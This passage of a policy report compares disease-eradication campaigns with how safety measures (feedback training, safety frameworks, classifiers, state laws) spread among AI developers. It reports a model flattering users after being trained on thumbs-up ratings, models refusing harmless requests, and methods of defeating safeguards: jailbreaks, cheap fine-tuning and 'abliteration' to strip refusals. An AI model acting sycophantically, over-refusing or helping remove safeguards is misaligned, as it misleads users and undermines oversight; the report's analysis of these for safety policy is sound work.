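Vaccine-derived virus also makes it risky to stop using the drops, because children born afterward would have no immunity to any vaccine virus still spreading. In an early WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping was more than 60 percent. Miller and colleagues therefore doubted that countries could safely give up polio vaccination, and pointed out that eradication yields a dividend only if preventive measures can stop. A newer version of the drops is less likely to regain its strength, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

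The success of polio campaigns also depends on the places that do least to vaccinate. In 2004 leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano claimed that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility, and stopped taking part. Polio spread from northern Nigeria to ten other African countries, and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to resume vaccination, but had to help organise extra campaigns for an area with more than 300 million people.

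The latest polio figures are mixed. *World Polio Day 2026* (The Sentinel, 2026) reports 48 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2026 up to 24 October. The table compares the two endemic countries with their position a year earlier. The earlier figures come from *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026) by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign.

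| Country | All of 2024 | 2025, to end of October | 2026, to late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 25 | 9 | 42 |
| Pakistan | 74 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 99 | 39 | 48 |

Afghan officials attribute the country's increase in polio cases to the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Returning refugees carried smallpox into Bangladesh in much the same way in 1972. In Pakistan, five of this year's six polio cases were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). The campaign aims to stop endemic wild polio this year and outbreaks of the most common vaccine-derived type by 2028, targets restated in WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It will almost certainly miss the target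 for wild polio.

Money is getting scarcer as well. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* reports that the polio campaign's 2026 budget is 30 percent smaller and that the campaign is US$1.7 billion short of what it needs up to 2029. Britain has decided to end its direct funding. Doctors quoted by Levin (2026) in *World Polio Day* criticise that decision, partly because vaccination rates are falling and the virus has turned up in sewers more often. Smallpox staff were also short of money near the end, but their campaign lasted little more than ten years, while polio donors have had to stay interested for 38.

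### Guinea worm

Guinea worm has almost disappeared without a vaccine or a drug. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans infected with the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through the skin, usually on the leg. The wound burns, so patients often soothe it in a pond, and the worm releases larvae into water that their neighbours drink.

Villagers can break this cycle by filtering drinking water through cloth, treating ponds and keeping patients out of the water until the worm is gone. Health workers teach them how and search for new cases. Cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 10 reported in three countries in 2025. Klepac and colleagues put the campaign's cost at US$350 million over three decades, a small fraction of what the polio campaign has cost.

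The Guinea worm campaign shared several of the smallpox campaign's advantages. A worm coming out of a leg is hard to mistake for another disease, the tools worked in villages with no electricity or clinic, and local people did most of the work. But the campaign missed its original deadline of 1995. Wars in Sudan and Mali kept health workers away from infected villages, and governments gave the disease low priority because it seldom kills.

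Then the worm appeared in dogs, and later in cats and baboons. Infected animals now far outnumber infected people, and they release larvae into the same ponds. Campaign workers now tie up infected dogs and treat more water. WHO has certified 200 countries and territories free of the disease, leaving six, and aims to finish by 2030.

Rich countries gain little from eradicating Guinea worm, which exists only in poor rural areas. Miller and colleagues note that the money therefore has to come from aid budgets. The campaign has progressed this far through goodwill, but it needed much less money than the polio campaign.

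### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a disease of cattle and buffalo caused by a relative of the measles virus, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. It killed whole herds and caused famines. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization led the final campaign against it, and international organisations declared it eradicated in 2011.

Rinderpest's history resembles that of smallpox in several ways. Walter Plowright and his colleagues in Kenya developed a safe and effective vaccine in the 1950s, but like Jenner's it needed more work before it suited the places where the disease survived. Later researchers produced a heat-resistant version that vaccinators could carry on foot to remote herds. Independent laboratories checked its quality. Klepac and colleagues add that both campaigns relied on local communities and kept changing their methods in response to field research.

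Herders also had a strong reason to cooperate, because rinderpest could destroy their livelihood. This mattered most among nomads, whose cattle repeatedly brought the disease back to settled areas. Somali nomads had also repeatedly brought smallpox back to settled areas, and in both campaigns they were among the last people vaccinators reached.

Unlike smallpox, rinderpest had wild hosts. Late in the campaign, researchers found a form of the virus in wild animals that was harder to detect because it was mild. But wild animals evidently could not sustain the virus for long without cattle, since it died out among them too. An animal host is therefore an obstacle to eradication only if the disease can survive in that host indefinitely.

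### Scores for eradicability

*We should not dismiss the possibility of eradicating COVID-19* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2021) scores smallpox, polio and COVID-19 from 0 to 3 on each of 17 factors that make a disease easier to eradicate. Seven are technical factors from an earlier review, such as a good vaccine and easy diagnosis. The paper adds three more technical factors and seven social, political and economic ones. It scores smallpox on only 16 factors, leaving out sewage testing because the disease has such an obvious rash.

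| Disease | Seven older technical factors (of 21) | All factors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 21 | 43 of 48 | 2.7 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 28 of 51 | 1.6 |
| Polio | 12 | 26 of 51 | 1.5 |

Smallpox received the maximum score on every older factor. Polio scores higher than COVID-19 on those factors, and COVID-19 scores higher overall only because of the newly added ones, which include high public concern in 2021 and the usefulness of masks and border controls.

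The paper describes its scores as preliminary and partly subjective. It also gives every factor the same weight, so great public concern can make up for a poor vaccine in the total, though it might not in practice. Polio's only zero was for recognisable symptoms, and that one weakness has caused much of the difficulty in eradicating it. The scores for smallpox also benefit from hindsight, since many experts in 1966 would have scored it much lower on feasibility and cost.

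COVID-19 has since become a worse candidate for eradication, because new variants reinfect people with immunity and the virus has spread widely among wild deer. Wilson told Scientific American that cooperation like that between American and Soviet smallpox scientists did not seem feasible in the current climate.

### The Montreal Protocol

Most countries gained from eliminating smallpox even if they counted only their own benefits. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a better test of what happens when adoption is costly. It required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans and were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Each country would pay to replace its own CFCs, but the whole world would share the benefit.

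Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so ozone protection is not a weakest-link good. This makes staying out of the treaty more tempting, because a small country's CFCs make little difference. Production could also have moved to countries that stayed out.

The negotiators dealt with both problems by barring members from trading CFCs, and certain products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Barrett argued in a 2016 article on environmental treaties that such trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and that countries are much better at coordinating than at making voluntary sacrifices or punishing those that refuse to make them.

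A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a country has 100 trading partners and loses 0.1 for each one it can no longer trade with. Joining the treaty costs it 3, after subtracting the benefit it gets from its own cuts. If m of its partners have joined, staying out means losing trade with those m, and joining means losing trade with the other 100 − m. It is better off joining when

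0.1m > 3 + 0.1(100 − m),

which means when m is above 65. If few countries have joined, nobody wants to be next, but once about two-thirds have joined, everyone else wants to follow. The treaty's authors reduced the risk for early members by providing that it would take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it.

Countries had reasons to join besides the trade restrictions. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund supported by richer members paid their additional costs. Chemical companies also found substitutes more cheaply than many people had expected. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. It is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed, because the other reasons applied at the same time and because an effective threat rarely has to be carried out.

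Scientists could also check compliance with the treaty without relying on governments to report honestly. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. WHO had no equivalent way to detect smallpox when Iran and Somalia hid their cases.

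If adopting safety measures puts an AI developer at a disadvantage, the Montreal Protocol may be a closer precedent than smallpox eradication. Governments could make access to their markets depend on adopting the measures, as long as enough large markets took part.

### Which features mattered

The table compares the six disease campaigns on three features that people often use to explain the success against smallpox.

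| Disease | Tool kept working in the field | Infections usually visible | No animal host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Mostly | No, wild animals | Eradicated |
| Guinea worm | Yes | Yes | No, mainly dogs | 10 human cases in 2025 |
| Polio | Partly | No | Yes | Endemic in two countries |
| Yaws | Yes | No | Uncertain | Abandoned, later revived |
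| Malaria | No | No | Mostly | Abandoned |

Smallpox eradication, rinderpest eradication and the Montreal Protocol all had the following features, with the best supported first:

1. People had a measure that kept working and that the least equipped users could afford and apply. Malaria eradication failed mainly for lack of one, despite its money. The measure need not be a vaccine, as Guinea worm shows.
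2. Somebody could find the cases or violations that remained. The yaws campaign had a good treatment but could not do this, and polio workers still find it difficult.
3. Every country that mattered had a reason to take part, and those without the means got help. The reason could come from the problem itself, as with smallpox, or from the terms of a treaty.
4. The people in charge changed their methods as they learned. The evidence for this is weaker, because much of it comes from people who ran the successful campaigns.

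Other features helped in some cases, but at least one success did without each of them:

5. Almost every infection was easy to see. This made smallpox much easier to contain, but rinderpest had mild forms that were hard to notice.
6. The disease had no animal host. Rinderpest had several.
7. Countries faced a penalty for staying out. Only the Montreal Protocol had a formal one, and it probably needed it most.
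8. Money was plentiful. It was for malaria, but not for smallpox.

This ranking rests on judgement and only three successes. If each feature were present in half of all campaigns, regardless of success, all three successes would share a given feature by chance one time in eight. Wilson and colleagues scored 17 features, so about two would look essential even if none made a difference. The cases are also not independent, because the people who eradicated rinderpest could copy what had worked against smallpox.

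A single case is more useful for disproving a general claim than for proving one. Rinderpest shows that a disease with wild hosts can be eradicated, and malaria shows that a campaign with money and political support can fail. No single case can show that the four shared features would be enough for the next campaign to succeed.

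## How safety measures have spread among frontier AI developers

Frontier developers adopted training on human feedback within a few years, though no law required it, because it made their models more useful. Written safety frameworks spread more slowly, mostly after governments asked for them, and several leading developers have since weakened the most demanding promises in theirs. Classifiers that block dangerous requests have spread mainly among companies that run their models on their own servers.

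### Training on human feedback

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which aimed to teach a program a goal that is hard to write as a formula. A simulated robot tried movements, and a person repeatedly watched two short clips of them and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. The robot then practised with the reward model, which could score far more attempts than a person could watch. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

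OpenAI turned the method into a product, which it described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's answers. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people preferred its answers to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The extra computing was cheap. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a day's work by a machine that does a million billion operations a second. Training the largest version on human examples and feedback took about 65 more:

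65 / 3,640 ≈ 1.8 percent.

The model became slightly worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, though mixing in some of the original training material recovered most of the loss. Refusing harmless requests could be a bigger drawback. In 2023, researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and it refused 38 percent of them outright.

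OpenAI made the new models its default for paying developers in January 2022 and used the same method for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic and DeepMind published their own versions in 2022. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, which it released in July 2023, and Alibaba described similar training for its Qwen models that September. The French developer Mistral released its first chat model the same month. That model learned only from examples, and Mistral warned that it had no moderation mechanism. Mistral's next chat model, released in December, also learned from comparisons. In January 2024, DeepSeek described using a simpler method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

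Developers have all adopted a similar training method, but they may use it for different purposes. It teaches a model whatever the developer chooses to reward, so using it does not necessarily make the model safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company attributed this behavior partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

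### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company lists abilities it considers dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It tests its models and promises specific safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. It may also promise to delay the release or stop training if those safeguards are not ready.

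METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that February, and xAI published a draft.

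By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices.

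METR also counted how many of the 12 frameworks contained each common element:

| Element | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Times at which to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
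| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 |

Model weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. They are also among a developer's most valuable assets, so a company would want to guard them even if it cared nothing about public safety. Fewer companies promised to stop development, which could cost them far more. But METR counted only whether a promise was present, and stating an intention to explore outside oversight is much easier than acting on it.

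Safety frameworks add little computation to each answer, but they require staff and repeated testing, and they sometimes delay releases. They do not make a model more useful, though they may reassure business customers and regulators.

Some developers have weakened their promises to stop. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026, its first major rewrite since October 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), this version replaced a commitment to pause even if competitors did not with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The index's reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

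Anthropic argued in its defence that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. That may be true, but if every developer makes its promises depend on what its rivals do, none has to stop first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

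### Classifiers against dangerous requests

A classifier safeguard is a separate program that checks users' requests to a model and the model's answers. OpenAI was already offering a simple version to outside programmers in 2022. Developers needed stronger ones because users kept finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's training to refuse.

In January 2025 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects, then used a language model to turn the list into many example requests and answers in different styles and languages. They used these examples to train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as it appeared, which could stop the answer partway. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

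These classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 260 requests. This made the product slightly worse for most customers. Anthropic had another reason to use the classifiers, because its framework required stronger safeguards before it could release a model that might help a novice make biological weapons. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, so it switched the classifiers on when it released Opus 4 in May 2025.

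OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent similar protection in July 2025. One classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answers were dangerous. In August xAI published a document about Grok 4, released in July, that described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. By January 2026 Anthropic had reduced the extra computing its protection needed to about 1 percent, and refusals in ordinary use to 0.05 percent of requests. Its new system starts with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little computing, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more thorough classifier.

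These figures come from the developers themselves. Outsiders have found the safeguards stronger than before but still breakable. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later.

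### Developers that give their models away

Classifiers are much less useful for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers without the classifier. Meta released a classifier called Llama Guard in 2023, and Alibaba released one called Qwen3Guard in 2025, but neither company can make people use its classifier.

Users can also undo a model's training to refuse. In 2023 researchers spent less than US$200 on extra training that removed most refusals from a version of Llama 2. Others use "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and erases it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, warns that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove.

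DeepSeek's safeguards depend on who runs the model. The company says its official service checks conversations for risky words and has a language model review the ones it flags. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek models without that filter. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. The center had a political interest in the result, since its report also warned against relying on Chinese AI, but the gap is very large.

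Removing dangerous material from the training data may be a more suitable safeguard for open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered a model's training data to remove texts useful for making biological weapons. This added less than 1 percent to the training computation and did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. The safeguard also withstood considerable later training on the missing subject. But filtering cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it, and the researchers tested it only on fairly small models.

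### How outsiders rate the developers

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Scores could range from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Home | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ |
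| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had still not published a framework. The three failing overall grades went to companies from three different regions, so poor performance was not limited to Chinese developers. Reviewers thought Chinese regulation explained much of the credit Chinese companies received.

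The scores partly measure how open a company is and how much it agrees with the Future of Life Institute. The 37 indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A careful but secretive company would score badly. A company could also score higher than it should, because the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful.

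*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and found that a company that copied the best practices of all its rivals would score 54 percent. This was three times the median score, which implies a median of about 18 percent. Most developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. But a top score of only 54 percent suggests that even the best existing practices have large gaps.

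The index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, which did the broadest testing, disclosed that outsiders finished some of their work only after many of its staff were already using the model. None of the nine companies had run trials to test whether its chosen flagship model helped people do dangerous tasks they could not otherwise do.

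It is also unclear who decides whether a company has followed its own framework. In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. It scored 84.6 percent on a difficult test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked about such tests for its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model. The article points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

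### Sharing between rivals

Developers most often share safety methods by publishing them. Two laboratories that soon became rivals produced the 2017 paper on human preferences together, and the classifier papers gave competitors a fairly detailed method to copy.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 percent of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, but judged OpenAI's o3 reasoning model at least as well behaved as its own models in most tests.

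Anthropic and OpenAI each allowed their main rival to publish unflattering results about them. But they chose the models, tests and timing, and mostly examined models already on sale. They also stayed wary of each other. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

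Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share. All six members at that time were American companies, so the agreement did not cover Mistral or any Chinese developer.

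### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. In the text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, to be able to shut models down even during training or internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also plan to build common testing methods, publish non-sensitive results, and warn each other of serious incidents.

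The Dutch government's page lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the signing. Sakana AI was the company missing from the Dutch list. The Dutch list may include governments that signed later in the day.

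Who did not sign matters more than the exact number of signatories. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either, and neither list includes xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral took part. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise.

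Whether a company has signed a pledge is also a poor guide to what it does. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call but had not published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Meta did not sign the Paris Call but has a framework.

### Europe's code and China's rules

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework and giving it to EU officials.

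Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. A company that declines must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Under the Act, the European Commission could fine developers of these models from August 2026, up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

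China has required safety checks for longer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. Under a 2024 technical standard, they are to test whether a model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. Many of the forbidden subjects are political, and the rules cover public services in China, not foreigners' use of downloaded weights. Chinese developers have therefore adopted a kind of refusal training that their government demanded, but most have not published plans for catastrophic risks.

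### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to make safety frameworks compulsory. The law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to those that also had annual revenue above US$500 million, including that of affiliated companies. They must publish a framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. When they release a new model, they must also report what their risk assessments found.

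The computing threshold leaves out some capable models. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek reported using 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model in 2024, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a thirtieth of California's threshold. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day need another law.

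New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the act covers almost the same companies as California's SB 53, except that it applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

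| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Yearly independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | US$1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | US$1 million, then US$3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | US$1 million, then US$3 million |

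Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists the New York fines. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, which also lists the Illinois fines. For a company with annual revenue of US$10 billion, a US$1 million fine is 0.01 percent of that revenue, while the EU could fine it US$300 million.

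The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, contains a stronger measure than fines. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the bill's audit rules, an auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and cannot receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

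But these auditors will check only whether a company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, not whether that framework is strict enough. California's SB 53 has the same weakness. It was already in force when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and it requires only that a company making such a change publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

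*Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Compulsory transparency may also have been all that legislators could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. California's governor had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

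The state laws can still affect companies elsewhere. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes them as a national standard in practice, because developers will not want to stay out of three such large states. However, the US government wants a federal law that would override the state laws.

Federal officials can also act without these laws. In June 2026, days after Anthropic publicly released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department relied on export controls and cited national security. The suspension was a much stronger penalty than a fine, but Anthropic had one of the more detailed frameworks, so the order gave other developers little reason to write better ones.

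### Which measures spread without help

Training on human feedback is the only one of the three measures that spread to nearly all frontier developers without government pressure. It cost little and improved each company's product whether or not its rivals used it. Developers also readily adopted other measures that served their own interests, such as protecting model weights from theft.

Only a few companies published a safety framework before the Seoul summit, and several of the largest waited until just before the deadline. Governments could evidently get companies to publish frameworks by asking. They have been much less successful at getting companies to keep promises that might let a rival get ahead, and all four leading companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have weakened those promises.

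Classifiers spread partly because some companies had already committed in their frameworks to stronger safeguards. Developers also benefit from using them, since they protect against the scandal of having helped a terrorist. The extra computing they require may have slowed adoption. If so, its fall from 24 percent to about 1 percent should lead more companies that run their own models to adopt them. It will make little difference to open-weight developers, because users can switch the classifier off.

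Developers have had longer to adopt training on human feedback than safety frameworks, which could explain some of this pattern, but the training also spread faster. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all adopted it or a similar method within about 14 months of ChatGPT's release. Nearly three years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, three of those four companies still had none.

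## Which features of smallpox eradication AI safety shares

AI developers have been quickest to adopt the safety measures that improved their own products. Self-interest also helped the smallpox campaign, but that campaign had a reliable vaccine, a rash that almost anyone could recognise, and an organisation through which rival governments were willing to work. AI safety may have only some of these advantages.

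### Who has compared AI with disease

The closest academic comparison is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), an Oxford-led paper in which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether economists' ideas about shared benefits apply to AI. They count disease eradication as a global public good, along with a stable climate and a low risk of world war, and they classify AI safety measures separately. A breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, is a best-shot good. Basic safeguards and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, much as a disease can spread from one country to others. Common testing standards depend on everyone's combined efforts.

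If AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it. Smallpox eradication had a similar problem. Every country at the World Health Assembly voted for it in 1959, but hardly anyone paid for it over the next seven years.

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) argues that most AI risk is like disease because it lacks the boundaries of nuclear weapons, which all belong to a handful of states and are kept in known places. Yang uses this comparison to criticise AI diplomacy, which people tend to judge against the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

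Other writers take smallpox as grounds for hope. The Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) announced a prize for William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov. In it, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called biology a role model for "other sciences struggling to help and not harm", citing smallpox eradication and the ban on biological weapons. The ban is a poor example, since the Soviet Union broke it while helping to eradicate smallpox. Some members of the effective altruism movement tell the smallpox story to encourage people who work on AI safety. They stress that people with little authority persisted while many senior officials doubted them.

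In a joint case study, also called *Smallpox eradication*, the think tanks CSIS and Brookings looked for lessons for the United States and China. The study attributes Soviet-American cooperation to WHO's help, the benefits to each superpower, and health experts' freedom from politics.

Smallpox eradication supports some hope, because it shows that bitter rivals can finish a hard job together. But the campaign to eradicate malaria, launched in 1955, failed even though its organizers were also hopeful and had far more money. Whether AI safety is more like smallpox or malaria depends on which features it shares with each.

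### Nine developers and 31 countries

Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries and territories in 1967. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine AI developers, eight of them at least partly based in the United States or China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore set binding rules for those eight, whereas WHO had to reach an agreement with each endemic country.

Unlike the list of countries with endemic smallpox, which mostly shrank, the list of AI developers is growing. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, noted that more companies had come close to the frontier that year, even though a training run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and developers were keeping more of their methods secret. The best open-weight models had clearly overtaken the leading models of a year or two earlier.

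Gleave argues that safeguards must cover every model above a certain level of danger, even if many better models exist. That level could rise if society gets better at defending itself, but if it stays the same while the technology improves, more companies will build models above it each year. The smallpox campaign would have faced a similar problem if the disease had kept becoming endemic in new countries.

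### A measure that keeps working

The smallpox virus never evolved a way around the vaccine. AI safety measures are harder to keep effective, because developers release new models every few months and users keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Malaria eradication is a closer comparison here, since mosquitoes became resistant to DDT.

Safeguards against misuse have improved a great deal. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within a week or two, according to Gleave. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) describes tests of four newer models. The researchers took known jailbreaks apart, recombined the pieces automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. The newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood every attack. However, the tests imitated a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI expects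 that an expert could find many more weaknesses.

It is harder to make sure that a model does not pursue harmful goals of its own. One approach is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to get. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

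Developers therefore combine several imperfect measures. Two safeguards that each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases will together miss only 1 percent if their failures are unrelated, but still 10 percent if they miss the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that combining alignment techniques helps only to the extent that they fail in different conditions.

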